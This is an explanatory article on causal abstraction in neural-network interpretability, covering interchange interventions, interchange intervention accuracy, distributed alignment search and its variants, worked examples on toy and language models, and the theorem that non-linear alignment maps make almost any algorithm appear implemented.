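The pairs task gives a case small enough to check completely. Call the high-level model's four inputs A₁ to A₄, so that B₁ records whether A₁ = A₂ and B₂ whether A₃ = A₄. The answer C is 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". The hand-built network that Geiger and colleagues compare with it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* has four inputs x, two hidden layers h and k of four neurons each, and one output y:

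h = ReLU(xW₁), k = ReLU(hW₂), y = ReLU(kW₃)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights are:

```
W₁ =  [  1  −1   0   0 ]     W₂ =  [  1  −1   1   0 ]     W₃ =  [  1    ]
      [ −1   1   0   0 ]           [  1  −1   1   0 ]           [  1    ]
      [  0   0   1  −1 ]           [ −1   1   0   1 ]           [ −0.99 ]
      [  0   0  −1   1 ]           [ −1   1   0   1 ]           [ −0.99 ]
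```

As before, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), so their sum is the gap between the first two inputs, p = |x₁ − x₂|. In the same way, h₃ + h₄ is the gap in the second pair, q = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer then computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q, and the output is

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The network answers "same" if y is 0 and "different" if y is positive. W₃ needs its minus signs because with +0.99, y would be positive whenever either pair differed, and the network would wrongly answer "different" whenever both did.

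| First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | Network's output y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 1 | 1 | 0 | same |
| match | differ | 1 | 0 | 0.01q | different |
| differ | match | 0 | 1 | 0.01p | different |
| differ | differ | 0 | 0 | 0, unless one gap is more than 199 times the other | same |

The constructive abstraction assigns the input xᵢ to each Aᵢ, the group {h₁, h₂} to B₁, {h₃, h₄} to B₂, and y to C, and puts the second hidden layer in the leftover group. The map for B₁ gives 1 if h₁ = h₂ and 0 otherwise, and the map for B₂ does the same with h₃ and h₄.

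Now take (5, 5, 3, 7) as the base and (1, 2, 8, 8) as the source, and copy h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base.

| Run | h | k | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | (0, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 4, 0, 4) | 4 − 3.96 = 0.04 | different |
| Source alone | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | different |
| Base with h₁, h₂ from the source | (0, 1, 0, 4) | (0, 3, 1, 4) | max(0, 3 − 4.95) = 0 | same |

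In the high-level model, the base has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, and the source has B₁ = 0. Putting the source's value into the base makes both mediators 0, so C becomes 1 ("same"), and the network also outputs "same". This is a fairly demanding test because the network outputs "different" on both inputs without the intervention, so an intervention that merely carried over the source's output would have failed.

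We can also prove the result for every pair of inputs at once. Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on p and q. Copying h₁ and h₂ replaces the base's p with the source's and leaves q unchanged, and the table of cases covers every combination of p and q. So the network's output matches the high-level model's for every interchange intervention on B₁. The same argument applies to B₂, and to B₁ and B₂ together.

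The result has two restrictions. One is that it depends on which inputs are allowed. In the table's last row, p = 200 and q = 1 give an output of 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the network wrongly answers "different". The abstraction is exact if the inputs are, for example, whole numbers from 0 to 199, but not if they can be any numbers.

The other restriction concerns hidden values that no input produces. Suppose someone sets h₁ and h₂ both to 3. They are equal, so the map for B₁ gives "match", but the later layers respond to their sum, 6, as they would to a pair that differs. If the second pair match, y is 6 − 5.94 = 0.06 and the network outputs "different" where the high-level model predicts "same". The map therefore has to be partial and leave (3, 3) undefined.

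Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a general method for mapping a network's activations to the values of variables in a high-level model M. The researcher chooses a group of neurons for each variable and a map for the inputs, then runs the network and M on the same inputs. The method maps a group's activations on each input to the variable's value on that input, and leaves the map undefined for activations that never occur. If two inputs produce the same activations in a group but different values of its variable in M, the method fails, and M is not an abstraction of the network with those groups.

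They apply the recipe to a larger version of the equality network, whose inputs are three shapes, each a pair of random numbers. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, or 531,441 if B₁ and B₂ take their values from separate sources. They confirm with code that the condition holds for every combination.

*Causal Abstraction* also proves that every alignment of this kind consists of three simple operations. Marginalisation drops the variables that M ignores, here the second hidden layer, and connects what came before them directly to what comes after. Variable merging turns h₁ and h₂ into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers. Value merging groups all the pairs containing a positive number as "differ" and leaves (0, 0) as "match". Losing this detail can make an explanation better. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, saying that it pecked because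 the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored scarlet. Similarly, the size of the gap between x₁ and x₂ can be left out because, within the network's limits, the answer depends only on whether the gap is zero.

### Changing coordinates before grouping

Because a variable may lie along a direction across many neurons, the definition also allows an alignment map φ, an invertible change of coordinates on the activations. Applying φ to N gives a network φ(N) that performs the same computation in the new coordinates. Each of its mechanisms undoes φ, applies the old mechanism, and then reapplies φ. M is an abstraction of N after translation if it is a constructive abstraction of φ(N) for some φ. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation, so the original condition still holds from N to M.

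The researcher applies φ to the activations from both runs, copies the chosen coordinate from source to base, and undoes φ before the network continues. In the "and" network with its 20-degree rotation, copying h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) wrongly gave "false". If we rotate back first, the base's hidden values become (0, 1) and the source's become (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88, above the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "true".

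Both neurons changed in that intervention, although only one variable did. How much they have to change depends on the base, so no fixed setting of the neurons means "the first input is 1". For trained networks, researchers usually have to learn φ from data.

### A mediator that is only a relation

After a rotation, we can still point to a direction in the activations. The other circuit for the pairs task is harder to interpret because it has no component for B₂. In that circuit, D₁ records whether the first pair match, D₂ is the final answer and C copies D₂. But we can work out B₂ from D₁ and D₂, because it is 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise.

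Replacing D₂ with a new variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, and keeping everything else as it is, gives a valid change of coordinates. The change is invertible because D₁ and the new variable together determine D₂. In the new coordinates, the circuit is exactly the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. Yet B₂ exists only as a relation between D₁ and D₂. If B₁ and B₂ are independent and each is 1 half of the time, neither D₁ nor D₂ alone carries any information about B₂.

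To intervene on the mediators, we have to rewrite the circuit's mechanisms:

| In the algorithm | In the circuit |
|---|---|
| B₂ ← 1 | D₂ copies D₁ |
| B₂ ← 0 | D₂ takes the opposite value to D₁ |
| B₁ ← 1 | D₁ is 1, and D₂ is 1 if the second pair match, otherwise 0 |
| B₁ ← 0 | D₁ is 0, and D₂ is 0 if the second pair match, otherwise 1 |

When all four pictures are the same, the last edit in the table makes both D₁ and D₂ 0, so the circuit's answer changes to 0, as the algorithm's does. Setting only D₁ to 0 did not produce this change.

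The table is slightly too simple, because each edit also depends on earlier ones. If we have already set B₂ to 1, then setting B₁ to 0 must make D₂ a constant 0, whatever the pictures show. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call such an edit an interventional, a function that takes the existing mechanisms and returns new ones. They require that edits to two different variables give the same result in either order, and that a second edit to one variable override the first, as with ordinary interventions. "Flip the value of X" fails the second requirement, because doing it twice restores the original value. The edits that set B₁ and B₂ meet both requirements once they are defined to depend on earlier edits.

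In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues argue that the vehicle of a mediator like B₂ in this circuit has to be the operation itself, not a place or a set of states. An observer can still read B₂ off the values of D₁ and D₂, so the claim is best understood as being about where we can intervene rather than where we can observe.

It is less clear that the circuit implements the algorithm. The paper proposes that a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction of the system after translation, and the circuit meets that condition. The paper leans towards accepting this minimal sense of implementation while denying that every implementation explains much. If a child solved the task the way the circuit does, we might not want to credit the child with representing whether the two faces match. I think this division is reasonable, but it depends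 heavily on which translations φ are allowed. A rotation changes the description only modestly, but if φ is unrestricted, the condition is far too easy to meet.

### Scores below 100%

No trained language model is likely to satisfy the condition perfectly, so researchers measure how closely it holds. *Causal Abstraction* defines approximate abstraction using three things the researcher chooses, which are a measure of how similar two high-level states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the mean, that combines the similarity scores into one number.

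These choices can matter a lot. One of the paper's examples compares ordinary addition with a model that adds only multiples of ten. Suppose we round each number down to a multiple of ten before giving it to the model. For 14 + 23, the model adds 10 and 20 to get 30, which matches the true sum of 37 rounded down. For 17 + 25 it also gets 30, but the true sum of 42 rounds down to 40, so the model is off by 10. This error occurs whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible combinations. The average error is therefore 4.5, the figure the paper gives, and the model is exactly right 55% of the time. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* measures the worst case instead, which here is an error of 10. If every number in the test ended in a digit from 0 to 4, the model would make no errors.

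The usual score for neural networks is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output is the one M predicts

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is approximate abstraction with a similarity of 1 if the outputs of the network and the high-level model M match after a swap and 0 if they don't, averaged over a chosen set of base and source inputs. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the rate at which M predicts the network's ordinary behaviour.

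A hypothesis can be false even if its IIA is above 90%. The "and" network has four possible inputs, so there are 16 combinations of base and source. If we test the hypothesis that the neuron h₁ holds the first input, the network gives the predicted answer in 15 of them. The only failure is the combination of (0, 1) and (1, 1) above. The wrong hypothesis therefore has an IIA of 94%, compared with 100% for the rotated coordinate.

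Most of that 94% comes from cases where the swap should not change the answer. The hypothesis predicts no change in 12 of the 16 cases, so an intervention that did nothing would score 75%. Copying h₁ succeeds in three of the four remaining cases, compared with none for doing nothing. The income example has the same weakness, because gender affects only the middle-income occupations. If a third of the biographies are in those occupations and half of the swaps change the gender, one swap in six should change the behaviour class, and a location with no connection to gender would score 83%. Anyone reporting an IIA should also give the score for doing nothing, or a separate figure for the swaps that should make a difference.

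The average also doesn't show where the failures are. A 10% failure rate could be noise spread over all occupations, or the hypothesis could be wrong about every lecturer. *Causal Abstraction* points out that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs, and for those an average over all inputs is the wrong statistic. IIA also ignores the size of an effect. A swap that lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% can count as a complete success, while one that lowers it from 99% to 51% counts as a failure.

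Even a perfect IIA covers only the interventions tested. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a method for locating variables in networks, notes that a high IIA supports a correspondence on the tested pairs but doesn't by itself establish a constructive abstraction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that constructive abstraction strictly requires agreement for every compatible pair of interventions on the network and the model, including those that set activations to values no source input would produce. It also shows that a feature the network doesn't use can pass interchange tests, even when φ is only a rotation.

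## Finding the variables when a high-level model is given

After proposing a high-level model, a researcher still has to find its variables in the network. Guessing rarely works, because a variable can lie along a direction across thousands of neurons. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such directions by training. Earlier studies had tried one group of neurons after another and kept the group with the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of activation swaps after which the network gives the answer the high-level model predicts.

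### How distributed alignment search works

For the income example, the procedure is:

1. Choose the high-level model M and pick a layer of the network to search.
2. Choose a base and a source, and work out M's answer after an interchange intervention. If the base is a woman accountant, the source is a man who paints and the variable is gender, M gives class 2.
3. Run the network on both biographies, record the layer's activations, and multiply each set by a rotation matrix R.
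4. Replace a block of the base's rotated coordinates, such as the first 64, with the same block from the source.
5. Rotate back and let the network finish its calculation.
6. Adjust R slightly so that class 2 becomes a more probable output, then repeat with other biographies.

Step 4 can swap several blocks at once, with a separate source for each variable. If h(b) is the base's activations and h(sⱼ) is the activations of the source for variable j, the new activations are

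h* = R⁻¹( P₀Rh(b) + P₁Rh(s₁) + … + PₖRh(sₖ) )

Here Pⱼ keeps the coordinates in variable j's block and sets the rest to zero. P₀ keeps the coordinates outside every block, so anything M leaves out retains its value from the base. R is the alignment map φ, limited to rotations.

Training looks for the R that minimises

L(R) = Σ CE( p(h*), M_{Z₁←Z₁(s₁), …, Zₖ←Zₖ(sₖ)}(b) )

where the sum runs over bases and sources. The term p(h*) is the network's output distribution after the swap, and the other term is M's answer after the matching swap. CE is cross-entropy, which here equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to M's answer. Only R changes during training, while M and the network's weights stay fixed.

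The "and" network with its 20-degree rotation, where R is a single angle, shows why the loss doesn't use IIA itself. If we copy the first rotated coordinate, the network gives the predicted answer in 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source at any angle from 0 to 13 degrees, and in all 16 at any angle from 14 to 23 degrees. Because IIA stays flat and then jumps, it doesn't indicate which way to change the angle. Cross-entropy changes a little with every small turn, so gradient descent can use it.

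In DAS, each training example is a swap labelled with the answer that M predicts for it, whereas a probe for gender is trained on biographies that a researcher has labelled by gender. If M also used gender for painters, swaps between painters would get different labels, and training would push R towards a different direction. A block of coordinates is named "gender" only because M's variable for gender produced the labels, so DAS cannot be used to discover a variable that M lacks.

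### Equality, entailment and prices

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on small networks that had learned the pairs task, with random vectors in place of pictures. For the model with both mediators, B₁ and B₂, the best rotation of the first hidden layer reached an IIA of 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. A rival model, whose only mediator was the identity of the first object, stayed near chance (0.5). These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training interventions, so they show that a suitable rotation exists for those swaps.

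A flexible search might also appear to find variables that a network doesn't have. To check, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks that performed the task at chance. IIA did not improve in small networks, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large enough random network evidently contains some directions that happen to change the output in the right way.

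In their other experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car". One variable in the high-level model records whether the first of the two differing words entails the second (a taxi is a car), and another records whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found a perfect alignment at layer 9. But by training a further rotation inside the block for entailment, the researchers could split it into two parts that carried the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so a block that stores only the words passes the test for the relation. The same check on the equality network failed to split B₁ into the objects it compares (IIA 0.51).

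In all these experiments the researchers had to choose the size of each block. For a layer with thousands of coordinates, trying every size is infeasible. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with Boundless DAS, which learns the limits of each block along with the rotation. Coordinate i belongs to block j to the degree

mⱼ(i) = sigmoid((i − bⱼ)/β) × sigmoid((bⱼ₊₁ − i)/β)

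This is close to 1 between the learned limits bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁ and close to 0 outside them. During training β shrinks, which sharpens the edges until every coordinate is either in the block or out of it.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. Four high-level models solve the task perfectly:

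| High-level model | Mediating variables | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | Whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of limits, as one value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

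The boundary models fit much better, and taking the baselines into account widens the gap. An IIA near 0.85 is about as high as one can expect here, because the labels come from a model that is always right, while Alpaca makes some mistakes. The left-boundary model's higher score doesn't make it the better explanation of the two, since it is a weaker claim about Alpaca's computation and needs only one block.

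The alignments also transferred to new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the left-boundary model with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars and tested it with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 0.94 in training and 0.95 in the test. For the model with both boundaries, IIA was still 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". In a randomly initialised network of the same size, some alignments reached 0.69, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most frequent answer, and fell to 0 in these transfer tests. For a network this large, transfer is more convincing evidence than a high score on the original prompts.

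### Is 110 cm more than 1.2 m?

Candidate models are hardest to tell apart when they agree on every input. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, researchers gave seven language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" One way to answer is to convert both quantities to metres. In base-10 logarithms, this gives

- X = log 110 + log 0.01 = 0.04 for the left quantity
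- Y = log 1.2 + log 1 = 0.08 for the right one

Y is greater, so 1.2 m is larger. Another way is to compare the numerals with each other and the units with each other:

- N = log 110 − log 1.2 = 1.96, because the left numeral is about 92 times the right one
- U = log 0.01 − log 1 = −2, because the left unit is a hundredth of the right one

The sum N + U is −0.04, and the minus sign again means the right quantity is larger. X − Y and N + U are the same four terms in a different order, so the two methods agree on every question. The researchers call this number the quantity margin.

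Interventions on the mediators can distinguish the two methods. Suppose one source input compares 8 m with 2 km, and another compares 50 mm with 3 cm. If we take X from the first and Y from the second, the shared-scale model compares 8 m with 3 cm and outputs "left". If we take N from the first and U from the second, the left numeral is four times the right one but the left unit is a tenth of the right one, so the ratio is 0.4 and the difference model outputs "right". The base's quantities affect neither prediction, because each swap replaces every mediator.

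#### What the errors reveal

Before intervening, the researchers studied the language model's mistakes. Accuracy was perfect when one quantity was more than ten times the other, but fell to between 75% and 79% when the margin was within 0.2 of zero (a factor of less than about 1.6). They then fitted linear surrogate models to predict how strongly the language model preferred the left answer, measured as the difference in average log-probability between the two answers. They trained each one on 20,000 questions and tested it on 5,000 others. The table gives R², the share of the variation in preference that a surrogate predicted, for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths.

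| What the surrogate receives | All test questions | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on N and U (such as "is N above 2?") | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Only the signs of N and U | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact values of N and U | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Thresholds on X and Y | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Exact values of X and Y | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The correct margin alone | 0.690 | 0.022 |

Across all questions, even the correct margin predicts preferences fairly well, because most questions are easy and every method gets them right. Near the boundary, it predicts almost nothing, but about three quarters of the variation can be predicted from two crude cues: which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. When these cues conflict, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m, the language model seems to lean systematically towards one side.

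The researchers repeated the comparison with small neural networks as surrogates, because thresholds give a linear model more freedom than exact values do, which might have made the first comparison unfair. Neural networks can learn thresholds themselves, and N and U still did far better near the boundary than the alternatives. This makes sense if the language model's preference depends on how a quantity divides into numeral and unit. X is the same for 110 cm and 1.1 m, so no surrogate that receives only X and Y can treat them differently.

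If a network converted both quantities but made a characteristic error for each unit, its preferences would also depend on the units. A surrogate can't show whether the network does this or compares the numerals and units directly, because these surrogates are fitted only to the network's outputs, not to the steps in between.

#### What the swaps add

For the DAS experiment, the researchers trained a rotation for each candidate model on 20,000 interventions and tested it on 1,000 others. Each intervention used one base input, plus one source input for each variable. The swapped blocks had 1,024 coordinates in total, or 512 for each of two variables. Exactly half of the interventions should have changed the answer, so a swap that did nothing would score 0.5.

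The swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit, where the network has processed both quantities in full. At that position, the IIA for N and U in Qwen3-4B-Base was 0.879 at layer 8, 0.913 at layer 12, 0.939 at layer 16 and 0.935 at layer 20. N and U scored higher than the alternatives at every layer reported. The pattern was the same in the other language models tested with DAS (up to 32 billion parameters) and for imperial lengths, masses and mixed units.

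Swaps for different models may differ in difficulty, so the researchers also matched the base and target pairs across models. Averaged over layers 18, 20 and 22, the results were:

| Mediating variables | IIA with matched pairs |
|---|---|
| N and U | 0.891 |
| X and Y | 0.808 |
| N, and each unit separately | 0.805 |
| Each numeral and each unit separately | 0.777 |

Two controls confirm that the learned rotation matters. IIA fell to about 0.5 when the researchers used random rotations, and also when they kept the trained rotation but put the source for N into the block for U and vice versa.

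The last row of the table addresses whether the block for N simply holds both numerals, as a block for a relation turned out to hold two words in the entailment experiment. If it does, we might expect swaps of the separate numerals to work about as well, and they work less well. But those swaps are harder because they have to combine four sources correctly, and the researchers did not test the possibility directly by training a further rotation inside the block for N. The comparison with X and Y is fairer because it also involves two variables of the same size. Even there, 0.808 is far above chance, so the activations also support swaps of the converted quantities fairly well.

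DAS shows that differences between numerals and between units are better mediators than converted quantities, and that changing these differences changes the answer. It doesn't test whether the network uses them crudely, because the labels came from the exact sum N + U, which always gives the correct answer. The study's claim that the network relies on heuristics rests on the surrogate fits, which involve no interventions. One could test that claim with interventions by running DAS with a high-level model that adds up thresholds, whose labels would include the network's typical errors.

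The researchers claim only that their account does better than the alternatives they tested. They say their methods do not identify a unique mechanism or rule out exact computation, which could coexist with heuristics in one network. Their surrogates are mostly linear, and their swaps cover only linear subspaces. The study also concerns questions answered briefly, without written reasoning. When the researchers gave such questions to a version of Qwen3 that reasons in writing, it often converted the units explicitly, writing, for example, that 4.597 cm is 45.97 mm.

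### A search that failed

Schoolbook addition offers an unusually clear high-level model. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the digits in column i and cᵢ is the carry that enters it, then

- the output digit is (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10
- the next carry, cᵢ₊₁, is 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) searched for the carry in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. One was trained only on example answers, and the other also went through later training stages, ending with reinforcement learning. No carry enters the tens column in 1342 + 2123 = 3465, so swapping in a carry of 1 from another problem should change the answer to 3475.

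Dalton ran Boundless DAS with 1,024 training pairs, tried four layers and two positions, and tested the best result on 64 new pairs. The swap produced the predicted answer in one case (1.6%) for the earlier version and eight cases (12.5%) for the later one. A useless swap would score close to zero here, rather than the 0.5 it scores in the quantity study, because every swap should change the answer to one particular number. The later version's result is above that baseline but much too low to count as control of the carry. Directly replacing the activations of eight tokens at layer 27 never produced the predicted answer.

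The activations at the end of the prompt nevertheless contained information about the carry. Linear probes identified the incoming carry 71% of the time in one version and 74% in the other, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But moving the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect on the answer than moving them along random directions.

It is tempting to conclude that these networks don't add as schoolchildren do. The failure allows for that, but also for several less interesting explanations:

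- The carry may lie in a curved or otherwise non-linear form that no rotation can isolate, or across several tokens and layers.
- Training may have stopped at a poor rotation. DAS scored only 3.1% and 9.4% on the 256 pairs that Dalton used to choose between settings, so the search never found a good solution that then failed to generalise.
- The network may have other routes to the same information. In a separate experiment on written reasoning, blocking attention to one statement about a carry was no more disruptive than blocking a random statement. Blocking the preceding statement as well was clearly more disruptive in the later version.

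Dalton concludes that the null results could reflect either an unsuitable carry model or limits in the location or the optimisation. Wu and colleagues gave the same warning about Boundless DAS in 2023, and added that researchers can only test the models they think of. A failed search is stronger evidence that a variable is absent when the same procedure finds a variable known to be present in a comparable network, but even then it is evidence only about the kinds of representation that the procedure can find.

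### Models that hold for only some inputs

Many searches find only a partial match, with an IIA of perhaps 70%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the study of three-number addition in GPT-2 small, addresses this by combining models, with the input determining which one applies. Up to layer 4, the researchers could swap each of the three numbers X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, only the total remained. Between those layers, no single informative model fitted all inputs.

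A combined model might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and specify no intermediate steps for larger values of X. The last part is trivially accurate because its only mediator is the total. The researchers define a combined model's strength as the share of inputs that are assigned a non-trivial model. Strength trades off against accuracy, since a combined model that uses the trivial model for every input has perfect IIA but zero strength.

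On a task with 64 logical formulas, single models covered at most half of the inputs at a perfect IIA, while combinations covered 75% or 88%. When the required IIA was lowered to 0.8, single models already covered every input, so combining them gained nothing. A weakness is that an algorithm assigned inputs to models after the swaps, based on which had succeeded, so there may be no other reason why the inputs in a group belong together.

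Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, combined high-level models differently, with every mechanism active on every input. Their language models read that a technician uses "they" and a customer uses "she", then filled in a pronoun for the technician. Copying the technician's stated pronoun gives "they", repeating the most recent pronoun gives "she", and following the stereotype gives "he". Boundless DAS found directions for all three mechanisms, but none explained the behaviour alone. A weighted mixture matched the output probabilities with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure is lenient, since similarity was still above 0.85 in 29 of 30 cases with only one of the three mechanisms left in the mixture. Leaving out the correct mechanism, the stated pronoun, sometimes improved the match.

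*Bucketing the Good Apples* presents a method for finding which inputs a high-level model holds for and testing the answer on new ones. The researchers draw a graph in which each input is a point, and join two points if swaps in both directions give the predicted result. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined, and train a classifier to predict which unseen inputs belong to each group.

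In one test, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of all pairs were joined, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one. It failed for those in the middle. A classifier based on the network's internal features picked out new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

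A high score within a group can also be uninformative. The researchers looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a variable representing the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within the English-speaking cities and within the Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should not change the output, so a block with no information about language would also score well. The researchers therefore conclude that the block doesn't represent language in general.

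A group of inputs is more informative when the variable still takes different values within it. The same researchers trained GPT-2 small to compute (A and B) or C, which is equivalent to (A or C) and (B or C). Their first hypothesis had one variable, the final answer, and they found a block at layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. In the group where the hypothesis worked, "A and B" was always false, which reduces the formula to C, and C still took both values. The block evidently carried C, and the hypothesis needed a separate variable for "A and B". They added it, repeated the procedure and separated A from B, which suggests that the model computes the first formula rather than its equivalent. A researcher must still define the task and propose the starting hypothesis, and most tests of the method so far involve one variable at a time.

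## Why a good fit does not show which model a network runs

If interventions on a network give the answers that a high-level model predicts, that does not by itself show that the network runs that model. Philosophers found a problem with this kind of inference in an early theory of computation. The theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping pairs the system's states with the computation's states so that the steps match. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that such mappings are far too easy to find. Suppose a rock warms up in the sun and passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄. To make it run a program that alternates between states A and B, we only have to label r₁ and r₃ "A" and r₂ and r₄ "B". Similar labels can be found for any program that goes through a fixed sequence of four states, so the theory implies that the rock runs all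 of them.

David Chalmers answered that a real implementation needs parts. As Geiger and colleagues explain, Chalmers describes a computation's state as a list of components. Each component must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another in the way the computation specifies. The rock fails this test because r₁ to r₄ are states of the whole rock, and none of its parts does the job of a variable in the program. Causal abstraction is a more exact version of the same answer, since it uses interventions to test how the parts affect one another. But it also lets researchers change coordinates before they decide what the parts are, and this brings the old objection back:

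1. A network implements a high-level model if some permitted alignment map φ makes interventions on the network match interventions on the model.
2. If we permit every invertible map, one that works exists for almost any pair of a network and an algorithm for the task it performs.
3. So the existence of a matching map doesn't show that the network runs this algorithm and not another.

### The theorem

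The controversial premise is that a suitable map almost always exists. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved it under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output can be reached from some setting of the activations.
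- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, the network implements every algorithm for its task that it has room for, as far as interchange interventions can show. The last assumption restricts this result to algorithms for the task the network performs, so a network that adds numbers would count as implementing many methods of addition, but not a chess program.

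The proof constructs the map layer by layer:

1. Give each of the algorithm's variables one new coordinate, and leave at least one coordinate unassigned.
2. Choose φ so that every coordinate, taken alone, is a code for the layer's entire activations. This is possible because there are only countably many activations to encode and uncountably many real numbers to encode them with. Since different inputs have different activations, each coordinate now identifies the input.
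3. To read a variable's value from its coordinate, decode the input and work out what the algorithm would compute for it.
4. Now swap one coordinate. It holds the code for the source, while the others still hold the code for the base. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for.
5. For each mixture, work out the algorithm's answer, and let φ⁻¹ send the mixture to activations from which the network gives that answer. Small changes to the activations don't alter the network's top answer, so there are enough suitable activations to give every mixture its own, and φ stays invertible.

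In the income example, the coordinate for gender might hold the code for a man who paints, while the rest hold the code for a woman accountant. The map sends this mixture to activations that make the network output class 2. Everything about gender and occupation is in the map, and the network only turns those activations into a class.

The hand-built network for the pairs task shows why different inputs must have different activations. Its first hidden layer keeps only the gap within each pair, so (2, 2, 3, 3) and (5, 5, 3, 3) both set all four neurons to zero. Suppose an algorithm's only variable is the first input, and the base is (2, 2, 3, 3). The algorithm predicts "same" if the first input comes from (2, 2, 3, 3), because the first pair still match, and "different" if it comes from (5, 5, 3, 3), because they no longer do. The two sources have identical activations, so both swaps have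 the same effect on the network under any map, and one of the predictions must fail.

The theorem doesn't apply to networks that lose information in this way, but many networks don't lose it. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are random. In the small network they trained on the pairs task, they found that no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations. The assumption about outputs can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

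### Learning the maps in practice

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search (DAS) with reversible neural networks as the maps. These are flexible non-linear functions with an exact inverse, whereas DAS normally trains a rotation.

In a network trained on the pairs task, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of rotations dropped sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two equality variables are no longer there. But with non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% in networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this last result, because it assumes a network that gives the right answers.

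The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task was to combine three comparisons, E₁, E₂ and E₃, and two formulas give the same answer for every input:

- (E₁ and E₂) or (E₂ and E₃)
- E₂ and (E₁ or E₃)

The researchers trained one network to store the two intermediate values of the first formula in fixed places in its second layer, and another to do the same for the second formula. They then tested both formulas on both networks, with these results for the second layer:

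| Formula built into the network | Rotation, right formula | Rotation, wrong formula | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (E₁ and E₂) or (E₂ and E₃) | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | almost no difference between the formulas |
| E₂ and (E₁ or E₃) | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | perfect for both |

Rotations identified the right formula each time, but non-linear maps could not, even though one formula was plainly the better description of how the network worked.

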